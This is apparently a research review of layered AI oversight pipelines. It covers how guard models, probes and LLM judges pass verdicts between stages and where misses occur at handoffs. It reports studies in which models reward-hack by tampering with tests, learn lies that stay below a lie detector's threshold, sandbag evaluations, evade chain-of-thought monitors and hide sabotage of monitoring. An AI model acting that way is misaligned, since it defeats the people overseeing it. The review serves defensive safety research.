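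Correlations involving the guard model are equally uncertain. They were low in the original test, between 0.014 and 0.110, but the guard model missed almost nothing, so there were few misses to compare with those of the other safeguards. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that it would combine well with them. The method has this weakness with any strong safeguard, and those are the ones developers most want to combine. The study also used two small, older models and single-turn requests, so its percentages may not apply to the systems that large developers run.

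### How much difficulty explains

Estimates of difficulty's role vary widely, partly because researchers measure difficulty differently. The shares below describe slightly different quantities, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Items and monitors | Measure of difficulty | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions, pairs of judges | Misses by the other two judges | 54–62% |
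| Agent actions, pairs of judges | Misses by the other two judges and the rules | 32–48% |
| Risky scripts, rules with a judge | Misses by the other layers | 76–91% |
| Harmful requests to Vicuna, pairs of safeguards | Success against the unprotected model | 71% |
| Harmful requests to Llama 2, pairs of safeguards | Success against the unprotected model | 34% |
| Sentence pairs, nine judges | Disagreement among 100 people | 7–14% |

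Kohli, the only one of these researchers who used people to measure difficulty, reports the lowest figures. An item that nearly all people find easy can still mislead every language model. Measuring difficulty with other language models would classify that item as hard, making a blind spot that the models share look like a property of the item. With a measure based on people, the item counts as easy and the overlap remains unexplained. Yang concludes that he cannot determine from his data how much of the judges' overlap is due to difficulty.

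An item that both stages miss counts as a handoff failure whether it was inherently hard or the stages had the same blind spot. Knight and Leveson made a similar point about their programs, writing that in operation "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". The cause does matter when a developer chooses a repair. If an item is hard only for language models, a rule or a human reviewer might catch it, but another language model probably would not.

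### Defences that stop different attacks

Some defences catch different things. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) used an online game in which players try to make a chat model reveal a password. Different levels protected the model with a search for forbidden text, a separate language-model check or detailed instructions not to reveal the password. When the researchers ran the last prompt from each session against all three defences, only 14.5% of these prompts were blocked by all three.

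That figure probably exaggerates how different the defences are. A session ended when the player entered the correct password or gave up, which means many of the last prompts had already beaten at least one defence. Pfister and colleagues do not compare the overlap they found with the overlap expected from independent defences.

The level that combined all three defences in a blocking stack gives more direct evidence. Everyone who reached this level had already beaten each defence separately, but only 2.9% to 6.4% of them beat the combination, depending on the version of the game. Some of the others may have simply lost interest, but the low success rate is more convincing than a result on fixed test cases because players could adapt their prompts.

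In a strict escalation cascade, the same three defences would have stopped just the 14.5% of replayed prompts that all three recognised.

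## When a verdict means different things to different stages

Yang's experiment on agent actions gives the clearest measurement of a meaning gap, in which a verdict changes meaning between one stage and the next. A gate's "review" verdict prevents harm only if a person looks at the action. GPT-5.5 gave this verdict for 47 of the 560 harmful actions and let 8 others through, so its miss rate was 1.4% if someone acts on every "review" and 9.8% if nobody does.

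The choice between these counts reversed five of Yang's conclusions. Each time, counting "review" as a catch favoured GPT-5.5, since the other judges gave that answer for only 2 to 17 actions. One of the five conclusions concerned GPT-5.5's own accuracy, though "reversed" is a strong word there because GPT-5.5 missed the least on both counts. It led by nine percentage points on the generous count, where the next-best judges missed 10.5%, but by only one point on the strict count, where it missed 9.8% and Claude Opus missed 10.9%.

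Another reversal concerned what GPT-5.5 added to a stack of three Claude judges:

| Harmful actions | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by all three Claude judges | 26 | 32 |
| Of these, caught by GPT-5.5 | 21 | 13 |
| Missed by all four judges | 5 | 19 |

The verdicts are the same in both columns. The last row differs by 14 actions, which at least one judge referred to a person and no judge blocked. If a reviewer would have recognised these actions as harmful, they are handoff failures when no reviewer is there.

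The fix is to give every verdict an owner, a named person or program responsible for acting on it, and a default for when the owner does not respond. Holding the action by default would stop all 14 but would also delay any harmless actions that the judges refer. Yang had no human reviewers, so he measured the gap but did not test this fix. He recommends that evaluators state which verdicts count as a stop, and report both counts when a judge often defers.

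An owner also needs to know how to read an intermediate verdict. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models, can label text "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe". The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares versions trained with and without the extra label on two collections of prompts, one with permissive labels and one with strict labels:

| F1 score | Permissive collection | Strict collection |
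|---|---|---|
| No "controversial" label | 70.2 | 86.1 |
| "Controversial" counts as safe | 80.2 | 75.3 |
| "Controversial" counts as unsafe | 67.9 | 90.9 |

The extra label helps only if the receiving stage interprets it to fit the local policy. The wrong interpretation gives worse results than having no such label. The Qwen Team's average scores use the better interpretation for each collection, but a developer would need some labelled examples to know which one to choose.

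### Different lists of harms

Stages are sometimes designed to check for different things, as in OpenAI's two tiers of monitoring, but differences between ready-made safety classifiers are easier to overlook. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, compares classifiers with 5, 9, 14 and 15 categories of harm by reducing every output to "safe" or "unsafe". A pipeline that does the same at a handoff discards the reason for the flag.

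*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used two guard models whose lists of harms barely match. Google's ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, covers privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses.

Suppose a chat model politely lists a private person's home address and medical history. WildGuard flags the reply under privacy. ShieldGemma has no privacy category, so it gives the reply low scores on all four of its policies and the software records "safe". If ShieldGemma runs first in an escalation cascade, WildGuard never receives the reply. If WildGuard runs first, ShieldGemma clears the flag as a false alarm. Either way, the cascade misses the reply, although each guard applied its own policies correctly. A blocking stack would have stopped the reply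 because a flag from either guard is enough to block it.

One fix is to pass the category along with the flag and let each stage clear only the categories it covers. A translation table between the two stages' category lists may not be enough. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a single classifier whose own training and evaluation lists do not match one to one. For example, the evaluation list puts child abuse under "health", where the training list has a category for people who need suicide support.

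Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two classifiers. It is 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports low agreement among four harm classifiers that judged the same benchmarks. Most pairs had a kappa below 0.20, and the highest was 0.38.

*MUSE* (2026) shows how much the disagreement between two judges can depend on how one judge's verdicts are translated into the other's. It compares WildGuard with a GPT-5.2 judge that can label a reply as partial compliance with a harmful request. On 290 replies from longer conversations, the two agreed 62% of the time when only full compliance counted as unsafe, and 78% when partial compliance counted too. Counting partial compliance as unsafe therefore removed about two-fifths of the disagreements.

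Other disagreements are plain errors by one of the classifiers. *Bielik Guard* (2026) tested a small version of Llama Guard on Polish text and found that only 7.8% of its flags were correct. The paper argues that the rest were wrong even by Llama Guard's own definitions. Such errors are failures of a single stage, and a shared category list would not fix them.

### Sharing one written policy

One remedy for mismatched lists is to give every stage the same written policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests this with the moderation rules of the social network Bluesky. Two models given the same rules usually agreed on posts that moderators had acted on, scoring 0.78 on a measure similar to kappa. That measure tends to give higher values than kappa when one label is much more common, so the score is not directly comparable with the kappas above. When models disagreed,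 they tended to cite different rules. People asked to pick the better decision agreed with each other only weakly (a kappa of 0.27), so some of these cases probably have no settled answer under the policy.

A judge's verdict can also depend on how the policy is worded. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote a safety policy in ways that three annotators certified as equivalent, then asked judges to assess the same agent behaviour again. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than repeating the original prompt did. For three of the four small judges, the most disruptive edit was moving the exceptions into their own section at the start. For a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the rewrites changed no more verdicts than repetition did. Two teams that paraphrase one policy for their own stages may therefore get different verdicts from the same small judge.

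A guard may also ignore the policy it receives. *LPG* (2026) describes a test that takes an item that breaks one rule, deletes that rule from the policy and checks whether the verdict changes to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard built to follow custom policies, did so in only 36%. A developer can run this test on every stage before relying on a shared policy.

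### Why 0.8 from one stage is not 0.8 from another

Scores are even easier to misread than labels, because they all appear to use the same scale. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven moderation systems the same sentences, built from templates. The average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 on Google's Perspective API to 0.943 on Mistral's moderation service. OpenAI's service appeared to start flagging sentences at a score of about 0.40, and Mistral's at 0.629. OpenAI's service would therefore flag a sentence it scored at 0.5, while Mistral's would pass a sentence with the same score.

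No single conversion formula would fix this. For hateful sentences about "woke people", Mistral's average score was 0.53 higher than OpenAI's, but for the same sentences about Christians it was only 0.16 higher. The sentences were artificial, so these gaps may differ in real traffic.

A score of 0.8 can mean different things at two calibrated stages if developers calibrated them on different mixtures of harmful and harmless exchanges. Suppose a probe is well calibrated on a test set in which half the exchanges are harmful. A score of 0.8 then means that harmful exchanges get this score four times as often as harmless ones. If only one real exchange in 1,000 is harmful, the odds that an exchange with this score is harmful are 4 × 1/999, or about 0.4%. The next stage receives a different mixture again, because the probe has removed most of the harmless exchanges. A rule that adopts the verdict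 of the stage with the more extreme score could easily pick the wrong one.

The usual fix is to recalibrate each stage on labelled examples of the traffic it will receive. One method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, an overconfident score of 0.98 becomes 0.875. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that temperature scaling reduced the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy from 4.3% to 1.5%.

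The same paper also tested a guard that reasons before it answers, and 99.8% of that guard's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. Such scores leave no useful range for setting a threshold or an escalation band. With false positives limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

Recalibration makes scores easier to compare but does not make a stage better at recognising harm. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), a study of classifiers for images and text, researchers recalibrated an average of several scores and moved the thresholds to match, and none of the 127,428 decisions changed.

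### Thresholds that fail on new text

A threshold can produce far more false alarms than intended when the prompts change, even if the stage stays the same. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their activation probes to block about 1% of a collection of harmless general instructions. At the same threshold, one probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their main benchmark and 15% of those in another collection. A second stage designed for 1,000 false alarms from 100,000 harmless prompts could therefore receive 26,000.

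Topic partly explains the failure, because the benchmark's harmless prompts are counterparts of its harmful ones and deal with similar subjects. Alotaibi and Ahmed's other probe, which read an earlier layer of the model, was mostly detecting topics. It distinguished two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.87, but harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of only 0.64.

Choosing a very high threshold is a poor solution. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a guard that compares texts for similarity. Its developers chose thresholds that raised no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On new harmless replies, the guard flagged 8% from one model and 36% from the other. For the first model, the higher threshold also reduced the number of real problems the guard caught from 11 of 19 to 1. The type of request and the format of the source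 material had both changed, so the test cannot show which change caused the false alarms.

The error can also go the other way. In the study of images and text, one classifier's threshold gave a false-positive rate of 5.0% on the original collection but 1.1% on another. Its operators would see a short queue, but the threshold might be too strict to catch much of the harm.

When nearly all traffic is harmless, developers can correct the length of the queue without labelling anything. If they set the threshold at the score that only 1% of recent exchanges exceed, the false-positive rate will be about 1%. Checking recall is harder because it requires labelled harmful examples from the new source.

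Changes in format cause similar problems. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on agents' action logs and on custom policies. Every public guard had an average gap of more than 30 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on at least one unfamiliar format. They note that overconfidence leads to confident misses, while underconfidence fills the review queue with cases the guard had judged correctly.

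Pham and colleagues tried to fix this by rewriting each of 1,000 safety cases as a prompt, a reply, a conversation and two kinds of agent log. They then trained a small guard to give consistent answers across these formats, penalizing overconfidence more than underconfidence. On three unfamiliar test sets, the average gap fell by 35 points. The guard had performed very poorly on some of these sets before the training, so a better guard would probably gain less.

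### A different model under the same name

A stage can also change without its operators changing anything. Yang sent 112 batches of actions to Claude Opus 5, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was the model name recorded with each call. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the unfamiliar collection but only 32% in the collection used to tune the rules, so comparing Opus's results between collections partly meant comparing two models.

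Model versions can differ enough that the thresholds and staffing plans of later stages no longer fit. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions and raised false alarms on 4 of 379 harmless ones. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 but raised 76 false alarms. Switching from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 4.6 would catch more harmful actions at this stage but send far more harmless ones to the next.

The model version does not explain the whole difference. In an earlier run, also listed as Sonnet 4.6 in Yang's records, the judge missed 38 harmful actions and raised only 6 false alarms. The instructions and batch size changed between the runs. Developers therefore need to record the full set-up as well as the model's name.

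Yang recommends logging which model answered each call. His requests to the general name "deepseek-chat" all went to a model called "deepseek-v4-flash". Requesting an exact version also helps, and when he did so in a later run, that version answered every time. Weng and colleagues propose publishing a "Judge Card" for each judge, listing its model version, audit date, output format and the rule software uses to read its verdicts.

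These records show a change but not its effect, so developers also need to rerun a fixed set of examples whenever the version changes. The set should include harmless items, because a test on harmful actions alone would not detect a change in the false-alarm rate. Between Yang's two collections of DeepSeek verdicts, that rate fell from 8.5% to 3.3% while the miss rate stayed at about 8%.

### Between approval and execution

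A monitor's approval of an agent's action normally applies to the circumstances at the time of the check. If a file, web page or database changes before the agent acts, the agent may do something the monitor would no longer approve. Computer security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) introduced a test for it with 66 realistic agent tasks, in which one step reads a source such as a calendar and a later step depends on that source being unchanged.

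The delay is hard to avoid when a language model controls a web browser. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that the page stays live while the model chooses an action, and that the browser then carries out the action even if the page has changed.

The repair is to check again immediately before execution, but a crude check can block actions that are still safe. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that plans to put a validated copy of some data into use. Before it acts, someone might add a harmless audit note, or the data might fail a new validation. Either event changes the record's version number, so a rule that rejects any new version would stop the agent in both cases. Zheng and colleagues instead check whether the conditions that made the action acceptable still hold when the system writes the change. In this example, the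 condition is that the data are valid. This approach requires the approving stage to pass on its conditions along with its "allow" verdict.

Repairs of this kind have had modest success so far. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, *Mind the Gap* combined rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes and merged tool calls, which together reduced the share of completed runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. Browser agents are harder to protect because they cannot check a page and act on it in a single step, so even a last-moment check leaves a short interval in which the page can change.

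## Tests against attackers and models that adapt

Most of the tests described so far used fixed items. A real attacker can submit a request, see whether the pipeline stops it and try something else. Developers imitate this through *red-teaming*, inviting people to break a defence and recording what succeeds. Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed four successive designs of Anthropic's classifiers, and the last two were escalation cascades.

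### Four designs under attack

The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of an answer from a model without safeguards. A single attack that succeeded on at least six questions was a *high-risk vulnerability*. The largest bounties ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

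| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
| One classifier reading both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1–32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3–21 |
| Production cascade | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

The intervals follow from the counts alone, on the assumption that vulnerabilities turn up independently of one another.

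The first design was a blocking stack, in which an input classifier read the prompt, an output classifier read the reply, and either could stop the exchange. Neither classifier saw both the prompt and the reply. Some exchanges are recognizably harmful only when the two are read together, because the prompt determines what the words of the reply refer to. Each classifier could therefore judge its own half reasonably and a harmful exchange could still get through. Such a miss was a handoff failure, caused by missing context, if the output classifier would have flagged the reply had it also seen the prompt.

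Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. They reused the existing input classifier without special training for its wider role, so the change comes close to a later-stage test. However, a smaller model had read the replies in the first design, so part of the improvement may come from using a larger one.

Four of the 13 attacks on the first design worked on all eight questions, and the testers who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the second design worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. However, the second design needed 50% more computation.

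The third design, the two-stage system from the first section, brought back a handoff to save money. It needed less than a fifth of the single classifier's computation, although much of that reduction came from a more efficient second-stage model.

### Carrying the first score forward

The first stage of the production design is an activation probe that scores the exchange continuously while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its reply, so an exchange that looks harmless at first can still reach the second stage later. When the score crosses a threshold, the second stage, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads both sides of the exchange. In a month-long trial on real traffic starting on 1 December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to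 the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

In a simple cascade, the second stage replaces the first stage's verdict. The production system combines the two scores instead:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Each *z* is the natural logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. A probability of 0.5 gives a *z* of 0, and higher probabilities give positive values. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a probability of 0.9 and the classifier gives it 0.2. The combined score corresponds to a probability of about 0.64. If the final threshold were 0.5, the combined score would stop an exchange that the classifier alone would clear.

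The formula therefore closes part of the meaning gap. A plain flag shows only that the score crossed the threshold, while the combined score also reflects how far above the threshold it was. The formula also partly protects the pipeline when the second stage wrongly clears a real harm, which is how Claude Code's auto mode lost many catches at its second stage.

The benefit depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, the probe's scores agreed less with the language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Together, the probe and the classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair of monitors on the same exchanges they used for testing, which usually makes results look better than they are, but equal weights did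 almost as well.

Combining scores can also let through an exchange that the second stage recognised. If the probe gives an exchange 0.1 and the classifier gives it 0.9, the combined probability is about 0.45, which is below a final threshold of 0.5. This can happen only if the escalation threshold is below 0.1, since otherwise the exchange would never reach the classifier.

The formula has no effect below the escalation threshold, because there is no second score to combine. The probe's low score is final for about 94.5% of traffic. An attacker who can keep that score below the threshold avoids the classifier, and a similar gap made the certified image cascades unsound.

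On the recorded exchanges, a probe on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, missed about 1.4% of the attacks when its threshold flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The production probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, so its threshold is probably much lower and it should miss a smaller share of those attacks. But the recorded attacks were fixed, and attackers who search for the probe's weaknesses might evade it more often.

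### What the counts can support

The counts are too small to establish that the apparent steady progress is real. All four intervals include every rate from about 10 to 20 per million, so four equally vulnerable systems could have produced these results. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities in the production system. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least as favourable to the production system as 13 to 1 would occur about 15% of the time.

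The evidence for reading both sides of an exchange is stronger. The three later designs all do this, and together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the first design, a result this favourable would occur between 4% and 5% of the time.

The most relevant comparison for handoffs is between the single classifier and the two-stage cascade, which added a handoff. Their vulnerability rates are almost identical, but with counts of only 2 and 5, the cascade could be anywhere from one-sixth to ten times as vulnerable as the single classifier. The cascade also used a newer model as its second stage, and a better second stage could hide losses at the handoff. Although the rates barely differed, vulnerabilities took less time to find in the cascade, at an average of 33 hours, than in the single classifier.

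The conditions of the tests changed as well. The first design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4 and the last guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the two cascades, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and showed testers the old questions with their grading criteria, which should have made the attacks more efficient. They also paid more for attacks that worked on every question and less for those that worked on only some, which may have discouraged people from submitting attacks that worked on only six. It is unclear which effect was larger. One tester might also turn a single discovery into several related attacks, which would make the true intervals wider than those in the table.

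The results of a bounty programme also depend on who takes part. No tester in the programme found an attack on the two-stage cascade that worked on all eight questions, but outside experts did find such attacks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The production system has no known attack of this kind, but its record comes from the same sort of programme. The study of seven safeguards had a similar problem, because its strongest layer looked much weaker under a second kind of test.

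Cunningham and colleagues report that bugs in the infrastructure around the classifiers created effective jailbreaks during development and red-teaming. They note that even a perfect classifier is useless if the software around it is wrong, and they recommend testing the system end to end. Errors in the software that connects the stages would clearly be handoff failures, but they do not report how many of these bugs there were or where they occurred.

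The published counts cover whole systems, so they don't show how many of the successful attacks were handoff failures. Anthropic would need to apply the later-stage test to each successful attack to find out. For the production system, this would give an answer for only one attack.

### Training a model under a monitor's penalty

An attacker can change only the inputs to a deployed model. Anthropic argues that this makes probes hard to fool, because an attacker has much less control over a model's internal activations than over its output. Training removes that protection because it changes the model that produces the activations.

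In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A model can sometimes earn the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. An obvious remedy is to lower the reward whenever a monitor detects a hack. The model can then raise its reward either by behaving better or by hacking in ways the monitor misses.

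Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested which of these happens. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it tamper with the tests for its code, and ran each version of the experiment ten times. With a simple penalty from either a probe or a language-model judge, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

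Given the rewards, an accurate monitor might have been expected to work. A successful hack earned 3.5 points before any penalty, but against a monitor that was right 90% of the time, it would earn about 0.8 points on average, less than the 1.25 or so for an honest attempt. Wong and colleagues tested this with artificial monitors that made random errors. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher.

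A real monitor's errors follow a pattern. If a judge misses a random 10% of hacks, the model cannot learn which ones will succeed. But if the hacks it misses share some feature, the model can learn to produce that feature every time, and the judge's average accuracy on the original hacks no longer matters. A threshold chosen on a fixed test set has the same weakness.

The learned evasion also worked on monitors that were not used in training. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used for the penalty fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues then gave the same responses to three other judges, built on different language models, and the accuracy of these judges fell by 30–34%. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and stronger judges or better instructions might have reduced the loss. Still, a developer can't count on a different language model at the second stage to catch most of what a model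 has learned to get past the first.

The model learned to evade the probe in two ways. It first exploited mistakes that the probe already made. Later, its activations changed, and the probe gave the same text lower scores than it would have given using the original model's activations. Running the probe on a copy of the original model would avoid the second problem, but it would require another pass through a full model, which would use most of the compute that the probe saves.

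Good behaviour during training does not guarantee that the monitor still works. A probe trained on examples of this loophole suppressed hacking, but in runs that presented the training problems in a new order, its scores drifted down by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a developer used that probe with its old threshold as the first stage of a deployed cascade, it would escalate too few cases, and the developer could not have foreseen this from the model's good behaviour in training.

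Better designs did improve behaviour itself. Wong and colleagues lowered the monitors' thresholds, added easier problems and used a more capable judge. With probes, they removed flagged responses from training instead of penalising them, which gives the model less information about what the probe detects. They tried these changes on two other tasks and measured the undesired behaviour directly, without relying on the monitor:

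| Task | Undesired behaviour | Reduction with improved probe | Reduction with improved judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Writing biographies | Inventing facts | 9% | 86.2% |

In the medical task, both reductions brought the behaviour down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe did badly on biographies because it recognised only about 30% of the fabrications that emerged during the model's training, compared with 68% in its own training data. These results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers knew about in advance.

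The more capable judges also kept more of their accuracy during training, although all the judges had scored about the same on a fixed test beforehand. A developer choosing one of them as a pipeline stage could not have used those scores to tell which would stay more accurate.

### A model that can evade when told to

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of whether a much more capable model can evade its monitors, including cases where it did. In most of the tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to evade them, so the results show what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI also reports that Astra respects safety and security limits more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

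Many of the monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Astra has much more control over that text than earlier models did. When OpenAI told models how to write their reasoning, such as by avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not cause this by directly rewarding or penalising the chain of thought during training.

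The effect on monitoring was clearest in tests of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. OpenAI told both models to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. It then compared the first layer of its production monitoring system, which checks for many kinds of misbehaviour, with a monitor that looked specifically for sandbagging in the chain of thought.

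| Recall on sandbagged answers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised monitor of the chain of thought | nearly 100% | below 11% |
| First layer of the production system | close to 0% | close to 0% |

These figures allow a rough later-stage test if we suppose that the specialised monitor is the second stage of a cascade and receives only what the production layer flags. For Sol, nearly all the misses would be handoff failures. For Astra, at least 89% of the sandbagged answers would get past the specialised monitor even if it received them all, so most of the misses would be stage failures. As a model gets better at evasion, stage failures can replace handoff failures without changing the total number of misses.

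The cascade in this example is hypothetical. In OpenAI's actual system, the first layer is supposed to have higher recall than the second, so the second might not have caught these answers either. On a set of programming tasks, the first layer caught fewer than half of Astra's sandbagged attempts when the model was not told to hide them, and 2.1% when it was.

Monitors that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning did much better on overt misbehaviour. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack until Astra learned that such a monitor was present. The monitor's recall then fell substantially, even when Astra was not told to evade it, and some of the attacks involved no written reasoning. A monitor with the full record still caught every successful attack. In another test, Astra never escaped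 a restricted computing environment without a full-record monitor detecting it.

When OpenAI's production system hands a detected problem to people, it assigns a priority, and only the highest priority pages the security team immediately. If the system ranks a problem too low, people may see it only after sabotage has succeeded. In a simulation of the company's own code and services, OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage, such as switching off monitoring, and to hide it. A specialised monitor with the full record caught almost all of the sabotage, but Astra had some success in keeping the production system from assigning the highest priority. The card does not establish that Astra was aiming at the priority system, since OpenAI told it to hide the sabotage from monitors in general.

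The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra and concluded that it has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it actually does so. The institute also found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries provided to outside users were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. Even a monitor with good judgement would have had little to read in those cases if it depended on the summaries.

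### Can a model learn to aim at a handoff?

Cundy and Gleave (2025) come closest to an answer in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They trained models in a setup that works like an escalation cascade. A lie detector, a probe on the model's activations, screens each response. An expensive labeller reviews whatever the detector flags and always recognises a lie. A cheap labeller judges everything else and tends to prefer lies because they look like better answers.

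Cundy and Gleave simulated both labellers with fixed rules. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a true response 1 point and a detected lie −1 point. If the detector's recall is *t*, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

Lying indiscriminately earns more on average than the 1 point for honesty only when the detector's recall, *t*, is below one-third. Yet models that learned by trying out their own responses lied more than 85% of the time when recall was below roughly 70–75%. At 70% recall, indiscriminate lying would have earned −0.1 points on average, so the models had almost certainly learned to tell lies that the detector missed.

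The detector's scores support this explanation. One model, trained with a detector whose recall was 57%, lied in 93% of its responses. Almost all of these responses scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above the level of honest responses. The model had learned to lie in ways that raised the score somewhat, but not enough to trigger escalation. A lower threshold would still have caught many of the lies, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

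These lies were all handoff failures, since the expensive labeller would have recognised every one of them. But the experiment made this inevitable because the second stage could not make mistakes, which left the threshold as the only weakness. Cundy and Gleave showed that a model can learn to stay below an escalation threshold, but not that it would do so rather than try to fool a fallible second stage.

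Training did not always produce evasion. When the detector's recall was 95%, the trained model lied in only 8% of its responses. A stronger penalty for departing from an honest reference model also kept models truthful when recall was about 70%. Models trained on fixed pairs of responses, rather than on responses they generated during training, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of recall, probably because they had little chance to discover what the detector missed.

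Reviewing the flagged cases may also make the detector harder to learn. In a preliminary variant, Cundy and Gleave removed the expensive labeller and treated every flag as proof of a lie. The results were similar up to about 90% recall, but above that one model lied much more. They suggest that penalties for truthful responses gave the model extra information about the detector's boundary. A second stage that corrects false alarms removes those penalties, so the model doesn't get that information.

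No published study appears to have trained a model against a pipeline in which every stage can err and then identified where the misses occurred. It is therefore plausible, but not shown, that models can learn to target handoffs. An experiment could test this by training a model against a whole cascade and periodically running the later stages on everything the first stage cleared. It would also need monitors that played no part in the training, as in *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), where one judge supplies the reward and three separate monitors evaluate the result. If the model were learning to target the handoff, the share of the cascade's misses that the later stages would have caught should rise as training continued. The share could just as well fall, because in the runs by Wong and colleagues most of the evasion that the model learned against one judge also worked on the others.

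## What deployed pipelines report, and what they cannot see

A company could look for handoff failures by running the later stages of its oversight pipeline on real traffic that the first stage cleared. Most published figures, however, are accuracy scores on test sets or counts of alerts. The test sets contain only cases that somebody selected, and the counts leave out whatever the pipeline missed.

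### OpenAI's biology safeguard

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-tier safeguard against using the agent to make biological weapons. A fast topic classifier checks whether a user's message, a call to an outside tool or the agent's answer is about biology. Content it flags goes to a reasoning monitor, a language model that reasons before it answers, which determines whether the content gives dangerous help and whether the user may see it.

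| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it should flag | Anything about biology | Help with weapons, or substantial help with research that could be misused |
| Test data | Content resembling ordinary traffic | Deliberately hard cases |
| Source of the labels | Synthetic | Biology experts |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

The recall of a cascade is a product, but neither 0.960 nor 0.838 is one of its factors, so multiplying them does not show that the safeguard catches 80% of dangerous content.

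The 96.0% figure is the share of biological content that the topic classifier passes on, but the formula requires the share of dangerous content. Suppose that 1,000 exchanges concern biology and ten of them are dangerous. The classifier passes on 960 and leaves 40, which could include all ten dangerous exchanges or none. An undisguised question about a pathogen is probably easier to recognise as biology than the average biology exchange, but a person with something to hide has a reason to disguise the topic.

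The formula requires the reasoning monitor's recall on the dangerous content that the topic classifier escalates. OpenAI measured 83.8% recall on a set that included hard-to-classify borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Recall on ordinary dangerous requests is probably higher. But OpenAI tested the two tiers separately, so the result does not show whether the topic classifier would have escalated the hard cases.

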